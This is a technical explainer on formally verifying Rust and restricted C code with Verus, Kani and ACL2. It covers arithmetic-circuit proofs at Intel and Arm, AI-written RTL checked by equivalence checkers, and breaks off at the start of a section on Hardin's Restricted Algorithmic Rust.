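# Verified subsets of Rust and assurance for hardware controlled by AI

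## What Rust checks and what a verifier must prove

Rust is a programming language for systems software, such as operating systems, network services and vehicle controllers. Its compiler rejects most programs that could corrupt memory, a fault behind many security holes in software written in the older languages C and C++. Formal verification goes further than these checks. A person writes a precise statement of what a program should do, called a specification, or a contract when it covers a single function. A tool then searches for a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. A program that meets its specification is called functionally correct.

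Verification tools handle some language features much better than others, so one way to get trustworthy code is to write it in a subset of the language that the tools can handle fully. Every program in the subset is still valid in the full language. David Hardin, an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, took this approach with Rust. *Hardware/Software Co-Assurance using the Rust Programming Language and ACL2* (Hardin, 2022) is aimed at machines such as autonomous vehicles, whose designers build some algorithms as software and others as circuits, and must satisfy strict certifiers.

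An AI might control such a machine by writing its control code or by issuing commands while that code runs. What would a proof about any Rust code between the AI and a motor establish?

A small function can illustrate what Rust checks and what a verifier must prove. It takes a requested motor speed t, positive for forward and negative for reverse, and a limit L. It should return a speed from −L to L. With a limit of 100, it should return 100 for a request of 250 and 40 for a request of 40.

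```rust
fn limit_speed(t: i32, limit: i32) -> i32 {
    if t > limit {
        limit
    } else if t < -limit {
        -limit
    } else {
        t
    }
}
```

The type `i32` is a signed 32-bit integer. The compiler checks that callers pass two such integers and get one back, so they can't pass text or a floating-point value by mistake.

### Ownership and borrowing

Rust's best-known checks concern memory. *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of the Rust Project's official book on the language, gives the basic rules. Each value has exactly one owner at a time, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope, usually at the end of the block that declared it. If a variable `s1` owns a string and the program assigns it to `s2`, ownership moves to `s2`, and the compiler rejects any later use of `s1`. Without that rule, both variables would try to free the same memory. Rust copies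 simple values such as integers instead of moving them, so the caller of `limit_speed` can go on using its own t and L.

Moving values in and out of every function would be tedious, so Rust also has references, which give access to a value without owning it. Creating a reference is called borrowing. According to the Rust Project's *References and Borrowing*, at any given time a value may have either one mutable reference, through which code can change it, or any number of immutable ones, through which code can only read it. A reference counts toward this limit from its creation to its last use. The compiler also guarantees that no reference outlives the data it points to.

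Hardin's summary of these rules is stricter than the rules themselves. The 2022 paper and *Verification of a Rust Implementation of Knuth's Dancing Links using ACL2* (Hardin, 2023) both give the example that a program cannot store a reference in a local variable and then pass it to a function. Ordinary Rust programs do this all the time. The compiler rejects it only when references conflict, for instance when two mutable references to one value are in use at once. Hardin compares the rule to the theorem prover ACL2's rule for "single-threaded objects", which may be where the stricter wording comes from.

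The point matters because the real rule is the one that helps a verifier. Consider a function that limits a stored speed in place:

```rust
fn apply(speed: &mut i32, limit: &i32) {
    *speed = limit_speed(*speed, *limit);
}
```

In C, the two parameters would be pointers, and a cacould pass the same address for both. The write to the speed would then change the limit as well. A verifier for C has to rule out or account for that possibility at every write through a pointer. The Rust compiler rejects any safe caller that tries this, because the speed needs an exclusive reference. The verifier can therefore treat the limit as fixed while the speed changes, and treat `apply` as an ordinary mathematical function from an old speed to a new one. Brown University's *References and Borrowing*, an interactive edition of the same book chapter, states the principle as "data should never be aliased and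 mutated at the same time." Rust does have special container types whose contents can change even through a shared reference, and a verifier needs separate rules for those.

### What a program that compiles can still get wrong

According to *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), the Rust compiler cannot prove that operations marked unsafe are used correctly, that the program computes the right thing, or that it never panics. A panic is Rust's controlled stop when a check fails at run time.

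Suppose whoever writes the limiter, human or AI, gets one character wrong and reverses the first comparison to `t < limit`. The program still compiles, because the types match and no reference is misused. For any non-negative limit, it now returns the larger of `t` and `limit`. With a limit of 100, a request for 0 produces 100, so a command to stop the motor runs it at full speed, and a request for 250 passes unchanged. Rust's rules are not meant to catch this error. The Rust Project's *Behavior not considered unsafe* lists logic errors, deadlocks and integer overflow among the behaviors that a programmer may find undesirable but the compiler does not treat as unsafe.

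If a vehicle's controller keeps its speed limits in an array with one entry per gear, the code will look up `limits[gear]`. The compiler can check a constant index in advance. Any other index is checked at run time, and the thread panics if the check fails, according to the Rust Project's *Array and array index expressions*. The panic prevents the program from reading memory outside the array, but it also stops the controller. The secure-Rust guide from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, therefore includes a rule against functions or instructions that can panic. Another rule requires programmers to test array indices properly or use a lookup that can report a missing entry.

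The effect of integer overflow depends on the build settings. Suppose the speed is a signed 8-bit number, which holds values from −128 to 127, and the code adds a correction of 50 to a request of 100. The Rust Project's *Profiles*, from the manual for Rust's build tool Cargo, says that development builds check for overflow by default, so this sum causes a panic. Release builds, which are meant for production, omit the check by default, and 150 wraps around to −106. The limiter works correctly, but it receives the wrong number, −106, and returns −100, which is full reverse.

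Hardin writes that a build setting can disable the overflow check, but the check is off by default in release builds, so an engineer who wants it has to turn it on. A draft guideline for safety-critical code in the Rust Foundation's *Types and Traits* would forbid programs from relying on silent wrapping. Programmers would have to choose operations that specify what happens when a result does not fit.

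### A contract for the speed limiter

A contract has preconditions, which the function may assume, and postconditions, which it must deliver. The guide to Creusot, one of several verifiers for Rust, defines success simply: a function satisfies its contract when, for all inputs that meet the preconditions, the result meets the postconditions. Here is a contract for the limiter in the notation of Verus, a verifier that the next few paragraphs describe:

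```rust
fn limit_speed(t: i32, limit: i32) -> (r: i32)
    requires
        0 <= limit,
    ensures
        -limit <= r <= limit,
        -limit <= t <= limit ==> r == t,
```

The `requires` line excludes negative limits, for which the range would be empty. It also excludes an overflow, since the most negative 32-bit number has no positive counterpart and `-limit` would fail on it. The first `ensures` line puts the result r in the range. The second requires r = t whenever t is already in the range, and it is easy to forget. A function that always returns 0 satisfies the first line perfectly, and the motor never turns. (Contracts that are too weak become a larger problem when an AI writes them too.)

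The reversed comparison violates both lines of the contract. A request for 250 breaks the first, and a request for 0 breaks the second. But the contract doesn't determine the result when the request is out of range. If t is 250 and L is 100, any r from −100 to 100 is acceptable, including full reverse. To rule that out, an engineer could add that r = L when t is above the range and r = −L when t is below it.

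A proof of this contract covers all of the roughly four billion values of t. It holds however an AI arrived at its request, and whether the request is sensible, mistaken or hostile. It also holds regardless of who wrote the function body, since the proof is about the code itself. It does not show that 100 was a safe limit or that driving forward was a good idea.

### Two routes from Rust to a proof

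One approach, used by Verus, is to keep the contract and the proof next to the code. According to Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust*, programmers write both in Rust's own language, and the tool uses borrow checking to reason about ownership. Verus builds on a modified Rust compiler, so the usual type and borrow checks run first. It then translates each function and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides many logical and arithmetic formulas automatically.

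For each path through the limiter's code, the solver looks for values of t and L that meet the precondition and lead down that path but make a postcondition false. On the first path of the correct version, t > L and r = L. The result is in range because L is not negative, and the second postcondition does not apply because t is out of range. The second path mirrors the first. On the last path, t is in range and r = t, as the contract requires. No path has such values, so the proof is complete. In the reversed version, the first path has t < L and r = L, and the values t = 0 and L = 100 break the contract, so Verus rejects the function.

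When a verifier checks a call to a verified function, it does not use the function's body. It must prove that the function's preconditions hold at that call, and it may then assume only the postconditions. This approach scales to larger programs because each function needs only one proof, however many other functions call it.

Verus also checks for integer overflow before the program is built, so the check doesn't depend on whether the build is for development or release. Its contracts use mathematical integers, which have no largest value, so a contract can specify the true sum of two numbers. Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow* shows a function that adds two 64-bit numbers and fails verification because the sum might not fit in 64 bits. It passes once the contract requires both numbers to be below a million. The 8-bit speed calculation that adds 100 and 50 would fail verification for the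 same reason.

Proofs take effort, though. *Verus* (Lattuada et al., 2023) reports that a doubly linked list with 151 lines of executable code needed 116 lines of specification and 118 of proof. Verus checked it in about five seconds, but the writing takes much longer, which is why so many people want AI to do it.

Most projects also verify only part of a program. A programmer can mark a function so that Verus assumes its contract without checking its body. Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)* recommends this marker for the boundary with unverified code, such as input and output. In the motor example, the function that sends r to the hardware would probably have this marker, so its contract would be assumed without proof.

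Flux, another tool that takes this approach, expresses the conditions as types. The limiter's result would have the type "integer between −L and L", and Flux would also use an SMT solver to check that every path returns a value in that range. This takes less writing than a full contract and suits numeric bounds and array indices well.

The other route translates the Rust program into the language of a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, often with a human guiding it. For Hardin's subset, Restricted Algorithmic Rust (RAR), a tool called Plexi translates the code into a restricted form of C, and an existing translator turns that into functions in ACL2. The tools hax and Aeneas translate Rust for other provers, including F* and Lean. Aeneas relies heavily on Rust's ownership rules, which let it turn a function that changes a value through a mutable reference into a mathematical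 function that returns the new value.

The limiter translates almost unchanged, as one "if" inside another, but real programs are harder. Hardin's table compares the code that provers handle easily with the code that developers write. Provers work best with functions that always terminate, recursion, and integers of unlimited size, while developers use loops, assignments, and integers that wrap around. A translator has to handle all these differences, and translating loops and assignments is a subject of its own.

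In exchange, the user gets a stronger prover. Hardin notes that ACL2, with its library for hardware arithmetic, can reason about multiplication of variables and about arithmetic mixed with operations on individual bits, which is very difficult for most automatic solvers. Circuit designers need that mixture. But the theorem is about the translated program, so if a translator mishandles a Rust construct, the Rust code may be wrong even though the proof is correct. Both of Hardin's translators therefore belong to the trusted base, the components that must be correct for a proof to apply to the original code. Verus also has a trusted base, which includes its encoding of Rust into formulas and the solver it uses.

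### Why restrict the language at all

The simplest reason to use a subset is that someone has to give every construct a mathematical meaning, and a smaller language has fewer constructs. The idea is much older than Rust. SPARK is a subset of Ada that restricts features such as pointers and adds contracts, and its tools prove those contracts and the absence of run-time errors. MISRA C, a set of rules for C that originated in the British motor industry, bars features such as recursion and dynamic memory allocation to help programmers avoid common mistakes and to make code easier to check. It does not require proofs of functional correctness, so a limiter with a reversed comparison could obey every rule.

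Hardware is another reason to avoid dynamic allocation, because a circuit has a fixed size and cannot easily gain memory while it runs. Hardin prefers data structures stored in fixed-length arrays, and points out that the strictest level of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, also discourages dynamic allocation. The restrictions are less of a burden for this kind of work than for software such as a web browser, because the engineers would have avoided most of the forbidden features anyway.

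The standard Rust compiler also accepts RAR code, and the ownership rules still apply. An AI or a human who knows Rust can write it.

### The unsafe code underneath

Everything above about memory holds for safe Rust, the part the compiler checks. The keyword `unsafe` marks code in which programmers may do a few more things, such as following a raw pointer or calling a C function, but must make sure themselves that those operations are safe. Even a tiny motor controller usually has some unsafe code, because on most microcontrollers the last step, sending r to the motor, writes to a fixed hardware address through a raw pointer.

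The Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* makes whoever writes unsafe code responsible for ensuring that no safe program using it can trigger undefined behaviour. Unsafe code that meets this requirement is sound. Undefined behaviour means an operation to which the language gives no meaning, and the compiler may produce anything from it. Its effects can spread to other parts of the program. A fault in an unsafe driver could overwrite the stored limit, and a verified `limit_speed` would then enforce the wrong number. Safe Rust is therefore memory-safe provided that all the unsafe code beneath it is sound.

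*Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, counts roughly 34,000 functions in the library. About 7,500 are unsafe, and another 3,000 are safe functions that use unsafe code internally. Developers have reported more than 74 soundness bugs in the library in three years. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation opened a public contest to prove the library free of undefined behaviour, with cash rewards for completed challenges.

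The contest's main tool is Kani, a model checker. Its user writes a harness, which resembles a unit test but stands for all inputs at once. For the limiter it could look like this:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_limit_speed() {
    let t: i32 = kani::any();
    let limit: i32 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(limit >= 0);
    let r = limit_speed(t, limit);
    assert!(-limit <= r && r <= limit);
    assert!(t < -limit || t > limit || r == t);
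}
```

Here `kani::any()` stands for an arbitrary value. Kani takes the compiler's intermediate form of the program, unrolls each loop up to k times, and builds a formula:

$$\psi_k = \mathrm{SSA}(P_k) \wedge \bigvee_{p} \neg \varphi_p$$

The first part, SSA(P_k), is a set of equations describing every execution of the unrolled program. The second part is true when at least one check φ_p fails. These checks include the user's assertions and others that Kani adds, such as those for overflow and invalid pointers. If a solver finds values that make the formula true, those values are a concrete counterexample. If no such values exist, all the checks hold. One of the added checks fails when a loop could run more than k times, so Kani does not report success if the bound is too small.

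Loops make this hard. Delmas and colleagues tried Kani on a function from Amazon's Firecracker software that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. The loop runs at most 93 times, but unrolling it produced a formula so large that the solver had not finished after an hour. They then supplied a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and Kani finished in 0.54 seconds. But Kani proved only that the result is positive, a postcondition that a function always returning 1 would also meet. The solver could not derive the natural postcondition, that the result divides both inputs, even though it follows from the invariant.

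Contracts have caught real mistakes like the limiter's. Delmas and colleagues used Kani to check a function in Hifitime, a time-keeping library with users in aerospace. The function converts a duration to nanoseconds, and Kani found a sign error when they compared its result with a contract.

In the first fifteen months of the standard library campaign, volunteers and engineers wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, but growth in hand-written contracts flattened around October 2025, less than a year after the start. Amazon's team responded with Autoharness, which automatically generated 16,748 harnesses, and Kani verified 11,970 of them. Most of those proofs are about safe functions and show only that certain kinds of undefined behaviour cannot occur. Across the manual and automatic work, Kani verified 989 functions against contracts, which Cook and colleagues call the campaign's strongest guarantee.

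Coverage is thinner for unsafe functions, where the need is greatest. Autoharness verified 806 of them, about 11 percent of the total. Only 184 of these had contracts, and the other 622 passed with no stated preconditions. Some of the 622 may be harmless however they are called. Others may be dangerous in ways Kani does not check, and Cook and colleagues treat the group as candidates for human review. The largest gap is in generic functions, which work for many types. Autoharness skipped 9,635 of them. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) also reports that nobody has yet solved the challenges on atomic types and shared ownership between threads.

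The campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. It did find missing unsafe markers, wrong safety comments and incorrect results from some vector shift operations, all since fixed. Cook and colleagues credit the library's existing tests for the absence of vulnerabilities, which seems fair for the functions covered.

Kani does not check the aliasing rules, which require even unsafe code to respect the exclusivity of a mutable reference. This omission matters directly for verifiers like Verus, because that exclusivity allowed the verifier to treat the limit as fixed while the speed changed. VeriFast, a tool in the same campaign that reasons about ownership of memory, does not check this exclusivity either, though it does check that data behind a shared reference stays unchanged while the reference is in use. The Rust Project has not yet settled the exact aliasing rules,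 and Cook and colleagues warn that a later decision could invalidate proofs that are sound today.

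## Restricted C for arithmetic hardware at Intel and Arm

Restricted Algorithmic C (RAC) is a small subset of C++ for describing arithmetic circuits. It has no pointers, so its verifiers don't have to wait for the aliasing rules to be settled. Hardin translates his Rust subset into RAC and reuses tools that chip designers had already built.

The work began at Intel. *Modeling Algorithms in SystemC and ACL2* (O'Leary and Russinoff, 2014) described MASC, a forerunner of RAC. O'Leary and Russinoff objected that verification started too late, because engineers usually wait for a stable register-transfer level (RTL) description of the circuit, most often written in Verilog, while many mistakes enter earlier, in the algorithm. According to Hardin's *Hardware/Software Coassurance Using Algorithmic C and ACL2* (2019), Russinoff later moved to Arm, rebuilt the language on Algorithmic C, a C++ library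 with integer types of any width, and renamed it RAC.

### Checking a circuit against a C model

The Pentium division bug cost Intel $475 million, according to Pouarz and Agrawal in *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*. Testing can't rule out such arithmetic errors. Simulating an operation on every pair of 16-bit numbers takes 150 days of processor time, and there are about four billion times as many pairs of 32-bit numbers.

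Chip companies therefore use equivalence checkers, programs that try to prove that two designs always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Arm uses SLEC, from Mentor Graphics, which can compare a C++ program with an RTL design. The user lists which inputs correspond and how many clock cycles each design needs, and SLEC compares the outputs when both are ready.

Pouarz and Agrawal, of Mentor and Arm, compared Arm's circuits with a general C model that Arm had used for years. Single-precision addition needed two days of preparation and 40 minutes of computing. Multiplication took two months to prepare, because SLEC could not handle it in one piece. They first proved the result for the two lowest bits of one operand and then extended it a bit at a time, using the previous result at each step. Double precision needed 99 runs. Square root also took two months, and they had finished only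 the single-precision version when they wrote.

Russinoff (2020), in *Formal Verification of Arithmetic RTL*, sees two weaknesses in this practice. Engineers usually trust the C model because it has passed many tests, without proof that it is correct. The checker also works poorly unless the circuit is simple or closely resembles the model. The second weakness remains. Phadke and Eranki (2025), writing at Intel, list rounding and operand alignment among the things that keep checks of multiply-add circuits from finishing.

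Russinoff's solution is to write a new model for each circuit and prove the model correct as well:

1. An engineer studies the RTL and writes a compact RAC model by hand. It performs the same essential computations but leaves out timing and other details.
2. SLEC checks that the model and the RTL are equivalent.
3. A translator turns the model into ACL2 functions, and the engineer uses ACL2 to prove that they meet the arithmetic specification.

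If the RTL always agrees with the model and the model always meets the specification, so does the RTL.

The specification comes largely from the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic, which requires each basic operation to behave as if it computed the exact result and then rounded it. ACL2 can express this requirement directly because it works with exact rational numbers. Unusual cases are harder to specify because Intel's and Arm's instructions treat them differently, so each architecture needs its own specification. Russinoff (2019) reports in *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL with ACL2* that his specifications took more than two decades to develop and were checked against designs from AMD, Intel and Arm. Few control programs will have a specification that has been checked as thoroughly.

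The modeller has to decide how closely to follow the circuit, because a more abstract model makes the ACL2 proof easier but the equivalence check harder. One of Russinoff's examples counts the leading zeros in a 64-bit number. His model uses the circuit's method, which combines the counts for neighbouring slices, doubling the slice width in each round. He also tried a plain loop that scans down from the top bit. Both passed SLEC's equivalence check, but checking the adder that contains this step took 22 minutes with the loop, compared with 2 minutes with the original model.

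Division and square root need an even closer match between model and circuit. *Formal Specification and Verification of Floating-Point RTL with ACL2* (Russinoff, 2019) describes a model for an Arm processor that produces the same remainders and quotients as the circuit at every iteration. With this model, SLEC checked double-precision square root in 87 minutes. Pouarz and Agrawal needed 16 hours for single precision with the general model, though their design may have been different.

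### What RAC leaves out

RAC's restrictions serve the translation into ACL2:

| Restriction | What it buys |
|---|---|
| No pointers or reference parameters; functions receive copies of their arguments | No side effects: a function only computes a result from its arguments |
| No `while`, `do` or `continue`, and no `break` outside a `switch` | A loop can end only at its own test |
| `for` loops must compare an integer loop variable with a limit and then update that variable | ACL2 can prove that the loop ends |
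| `return` only at the end of the function, or at the end of each branch of a final `if` | The whole body translates into one expression |
| Registers have a stated width in bits | The model can match the circuit bit for bit |

The `apply` function from the Rust example would be illegal in RAC because it changes a speed in place. A RAC programmer would write `speed = limit_speed(speed, limit)` instead. To make up for the missing pointers, RAC includes two C++ templates. One passes whole arrays by value, and the other lets a function return several values at once. A loop that needs to stop early can include the extra condition in its test, as in `i < n && !found`.

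The rules on loops exist because ACL2 accepts a recursive function only after proving that it terminates. Without this requirement, as the ACL2 manual's *About the Admission of Recursive Definitions* explains, a user could define a function APP so that APP(x, y) equals NOT(APP(x, y)), and ACL2 could then prove anything. The termination proof needs a measure, a quantity that decreases with every recursive call and cannot decrease forever. RAC's form of `for` loop lets the translator work out the measure from the loop's test.

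SLEC is stricter about loops than ACL2. It unrolls them, as Kani does, so each loop needs a fixed maximum number of passes. ACL2 accepts a loop that runs up to a variable N, but for SLEC the programmer may have to write `i < N && i < 128`. If N exceeds 128, the loop then stops early without any warning.

### From assignments to functions

Russinoff illustrates the translation with a function called `add8`. It takes two 32-bit registers, treats each as four signed 8-bit numbers, or lanes, and adds them lane by lane. The addition is meant to saturate, so that a sum above 127 becomes 127 and a sum below −128 becomes −128. Here is the function, with added comments:

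```c
ui32 add8(ui32 a, ui32 b) {        // four lanes in each register
  ui32 result; ui8 sum;
  for (uint i=0; i<4; i++) {       // one pass per lane
    si8 aSgnd = a.slc<8>(8*i);     // lane i of a, as a signed number
    si8 bSgnd = b.slc<8>(8*i);     // lane i of b
    si9 sumSgnd = aSgnd + bSgnd;   // the true sum, in nine bits
    if (sumSgnd < -128) sum = -128;
    // otherwise, check the upper end
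    else if (sum >= 128) sum = 127;
    // otherwise, keep the sum
    else sum = sumSgnd;
    result.set_slc(8*i, sum);      // write lane i of the result
  }
  return result;
}
```

The type `ui8` is an unsigned 8-bit register, and `si9` is a signed one with nine bits. ACL2 has no such types and treats the contents of a register as a plain non-negative integer. The translator's first stage, a parser, therefore writes out every conversion that C++ performs silently. It uses two functions:

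$$\mathrm{bits}(x,i,j)=\left\lfloor\frac{x \bmod 2^{i+1}}{2^{j}}\right\rfloor \qquad \mathrm{si}(x,n)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x<2^{n-1}\\ x-2^{n} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

`bits(x, i, j)` extracts bits i down to j of x, and `si(x, n)` gives the signed value of an n-bit register x. The line that computes `sumSgnd` becomes `bits(si(aSgnd, 8) + si(bSgnd, 8), 8, 0)`, which treats both lanes as signed numbers, adds them with no limit on size, and keeps the lowest nine bits. Nine bits are enough because the sum of two signed 8-bit numbers lies between −256 and 254. When the program assigns −128 to the unsigned `sum`, the register holds `bits(−128, 7, 0)`, which is 128.

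The next stage generates the ACL2 functions. ACL2 variables never change, so each assignment becomes a binding, which names a value for the rest of the expression. The C statements `s = t + c; s = 2 * s;` become "let s be t + c, and inside that, let a new s be twice the old one." An `if` statement becomes an expression that returns a value for each variable that either branch changes. If a branch doesn't change one of those variables, it returns the old value.

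Each loop becomes a separate recursive function. Its arguments are the loop variable, the outside variables that the loop reads and those that it changes. The one for `add8` has this shape:

```lisp
(defun add8-loop-0 (i a b sum result)
  ; measure: 4 - i
  (if (and (integerp i) (< i 4))
      (let* (...)   ; new values of sum and result for lane i
        (add8-loop-0 (+ i 1) a b sum result))
      (mv sum result)))
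```

The function computes new values for `sum` and `result` and calls itself with i + 1. The measure 4 − i falls from 4 to 0, and the function then returns both values. ACL2 can therefore accept the definition without a proof from the user.

Many models use arrays, although `add8` does not. The translator represents an array as an association list, which is a list of index-value pairs. Reading looks up an index, and writing produces a new list. The list can omit zeros, so one of Hardin's examples uses just three pairs to represent an array of about eight million elements, three of which are nonzero.

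Russinoff deliberately kept the translator simple. Its output is not very convenient for proofs, but a person can compare it with the C++ code.

### A legal program with a wrong result

The first test in `add8` checks `sumSgnd`, the true sum for the current lane. The second test should be `sumSgnd >= 128`, but it checks `sum`, which still holds the result from the previous lane. The parser output and the ACL2 function that Russinoff prints contain the same test, so the translator reproduced the program faithfully, including the mistake. This interpretation is based on the printed code. Russinoff uses `add8` only as an illustration and states no theorem about it.

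The ACL2 version starts `sum` at 0. If lane 0 adds 100 and 100 and the other lanes add 1 and 1, it gives these results:

| Lane | True sum | `sum` at the test | Stored value | Read as signed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | −56 | 127 |
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 127 | 127 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 127 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In lane 0, the second test reads 0 instead of 200, so the sum passes through unsaturated. In lane 1, it reads the 200 left over from lane 0 and saturates a sum of 2.

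The error can also occur without an overflow. If lane 0 adds −1 and 0, it correctly returns −1, which an unsigned 8-bit register stores as 255. Lane 1 then reads 255, and 1 + 1 again gives 127. If the lanes held speeds for four motors, reversing one motor slowly could drive the next forward at full speed. Tests that used only small positive numbers would all pass.

`add8` obeys every restriction in RAC. It has no side effects, its loop ends, and its only `return` is in the right place. Rust would have caught one related problem, because the C++ code gives `sum` no starting value and Rust's compiler rejects a program that might read a variable before assigning it. But a programmer, or an AI responding to the error message, would probably set `sum` to 0 at the start, and the Rust program would then compile with the same mistake as the ACL2 version.

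Checks on the translator don't help much either. Hardin's *Instruction Set Architecture Specification, Verification, and Validation using Algorithmic C and ACL2* suggests running the same tests on the C++ program and its ACL2 translation and comparing the results. For `add8` with `sum` starting at 0, the two would agree on every test.

SLEC would find the mistake if it compared the model with a correct circuit. But Russinoff mentions that engineers have sometimes written the RAC model before the RTL. If they copied the faulty test into the circuit, SLEC would confirm that the two were equivalent.

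What `add8` lacks is a theorem. Let A<sub>i</sub> and B<sub>i</sub> be the signed values in lane i of the inputs, and R<sub>i</sub> the signed value in lane i of the result. For all inputs and all four lanes, a saturating adder must satisfy:

$$R_i=\max(-128,\ \min(127,\ A_i+B_i))$$

Any attempt to prove this for the printed function must fail, because 100 + 100 in lane 0 is a counterexample.

Even here the specification takes some care. Arm processors have an instruction for this job, and Arm's reference entry *QADD8* (2026) states the range to which each sum saturates. The documentation for *__qadd8*, the Rust function that exposes the instruction, also calls the additions saturating, but its formulas show only plain sums, with the result as their "8-bit signed equivalent". Someone who formalised only the formulas could specify an adder that wraps around, for which −56 is the correct answer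 to 100 + 100. The faulty `add8` would then meet the specification in lane 0 but not in lane 1.

### A comparison with a theorem

Russinoff does prove a theorem about `compare64`, which compares two signed 64-bit numbers. Its caption is "Signed integer comparison," so a reader might expect it to decide which number is larger. In fact it compares absolute values. If A and B are the signed values of the registers a and b, the theorem is:

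$$\mathrm{compare64}(a,b)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |A|<|B|\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For A = −3 and B = 2 the function returns 0, even though 2 is the larger number.

The code is much harder to follow than `add8`. The most difficult case is a negative A and a non-negative B. Flipping every bit of a gives |A| − 1, and flipping every bit of b gives 2<sup>64</sup> − |B| − 1. If the circuit adds these two numbers and then adds 2, it gets

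$$2^{64}+|A|-|B|$$

Bit 64 of this total is 1 exactly when |A| is at least |B|, so the function returns the opposite of that bit.

The same test works with 4-bit numbers, with 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 in place of 2<sup>64</sup>. If A = −3 and B = 5, flipping the bits of A (1101) gives 2 and flipping the bits of B (0101) gives 10. Adding 2 to these gives 2 + 10 + 2 = 14, which is below 16, so |B| is larger. If B = 2 instead, the total is 2 + 13 + 2 = 17, which is above 16, so |A| is larger.

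An ordinary adder can add an extra 1 at almost no cost, but an extra 2 would take nearly as long as a second addition. `compare64` avoids this by first computing two other numbers, using only operations on individual bits. If x and y are the flipped registers, then

$$x+y+1=(x\oplus y)+(2(x\wedge y)+1)$$

where ⊕ gives the bits in which x and y differ and ∧ the bits they share. The two terms on the right already include one of the extra 1s, and the adder supplies the other.

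This argument is about intermediate values such as the final total, but the translated ACL2 function names those values only inside nested bindings, so an engineer can't state a lemma about them. A tool by Cuong Chau gives each intermediate value its own function and has ACL2 prove that these functions together compute the same result as the original. The engineer can then prove one fact after another, in the order of the argument on paper. Russinoff used to write these functions by hand, which he found tedious and error-prone.

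ACL2 has a tool called GL that can prove simple facts about bits automatically, and Russinoff says it could have handled `compare64`. GL could probably also find the error in `add8` once someone had stated the theorem. For nontrivial circuits, he recommends writing a detailed proof on paper first.

### What Intel and Arm verified, and at what cost

For Arm's floating-point units, the RAC models were about 85 percent smaller than the RTL. For division and square root, 259 kilobytes of Verilog became 35 kilobytes of RAC and 42 of ACL2. The proof still needed 1,600 lemmas, and the modelling and proof together took three person-months. Russinoff's models for a whole floating-point unit came to 86 kilobytes, with nearly 4,000 lemmas. Earlier work at AMD had translated Verilog straight into ACL2, with one function for each signal, so the ACL2 code was at least as large as the Verilog.

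By 2020, engineers had used the method to verify parts of Intel and Arm processors and graphics chips, including high-precision adders, multipliers and multiply-add units, 64-bit integer multipliers and dividers, and many division and square root circuits. At Intel, O'Leary and Russinoff compared a model of a division and square root algorithm with verified library functions and found several bugs in the original design. They later completed a full proof. They also delivered a proof for a new machine instruction within a few days. Slides on the same project, *A Formal Theory of RTL and Computer Arithmetic*, also list elliptic curve encryption and show that Intel used a different equivalence checker, Hector.

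These results are strong, but dividers are well suited to verification. A divider has a precise specification that hardly changes, and a mistake in one is costly enough to justify months of work.

Russinoff acknowledges that writing a model from the RTL takes a lot of effort, but points out that proving the circuit correct would require much of this analysis anyway. He also acknowledges that the method's trusted base includes SLEC as well as the translator and ACL2. Hardin calls the translator "untrusted code", meaning that nobody has verified it, and suggests giving it a formal foundation.

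*Formal that "Floats" High* (2025) proposes dropping the C model and comparing one RTL design directly with another. It argues that C and hardware can differ in meaning and that C models take work to maintain. Direct comparison removes the translation between languages, but someone still has to show that the reference design is correct.

Arm still used RAC in 2025. Manjrekar (2025), in *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books*, automates one of the more laborious parts of the proofs. A multiplier produces many partial products and adds them up through layers of small circuits, each of which replaces three numbers with two that have the same sum. Manjrekar's tool works backward through the layers and checks that they preserve the total. It takes less than a second for a 64-bit multiplier. The tool is verified in ACL2, so it adds nothing to the trusted base. It also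 lets an engineer use a more detailed RAC model, which copies most of the circuit's structure and so helps SLEC, without making the ACL2 proof much harder.

### When a language model writes the circuit

Equivalence checking is now also used on AI-written hardware. In *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), language models write RTL to match a C reference program, one function at a time. An equivalence checker compares each piece with the C code. If the two differ, the checker returns an input that shows the difference, and a model revises the circuit, up to 20 times. With GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, many pieces failed on the first attempt, but most runs ended in a circuit that passed. The largest design had more than 1,000 lines of RTL.

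*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the result of such a check as an "objective functional-correctness signal". The result is objective about whether the circuit agrees with the reference, but *FormalRTL* has no counterpart to Russinoff's ACL2 proof, so the reference remains unproved. Some reference programs came from an established floating-point library, and Li and colleagues wrote others by hand. If someone supplied the printed `add8` as the reference, with `sum` starting at 0, the checker would reject a correct saturating adder, and the language model would have to reproduce the mistake to pass.

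The language model also writes the harness, a short program that specifies which inputs the checker should treat as equal and which outputs it should compare. An error in the harness could cause the checker to accept an incorrect circuit. For instance, a floating-point unit returns a numerical result and a set of flags for events such as overflow and division by zero. Pouarz and Agrawal compared both. If a harness compared only the numbers, the checker would accept a circuit with the wrong flags, so a person should read the harness even when the checker reports success.

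## Restricted Algorithmic Rust: an array-based set and a linked list

The software in an autonomous vehicle must do arithmetic correctly, but it also keeps lists, checks incoming messages and encrypts outgoing ones. Hardin wanted to find out whether the RAC tools from Intel and Arm could also verify code for these other tasks, and whether engineers could write it in Rust.

Hardin has in mind vehicles for land, sea, air and space. Their designers may want to delay or later change the choice between software and hardware for a component. In a 2023 talk, he notes that a circuit is faster and harder to tamper with than software. If an engineer could write the component once, in one language, the same source code and proofs might work for both versions. Most languages for high-level synthesis are subsets of C, and he describes his project as the first known use of Rust for high-level synthesis.

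### From Rust to ACL2 by way of C

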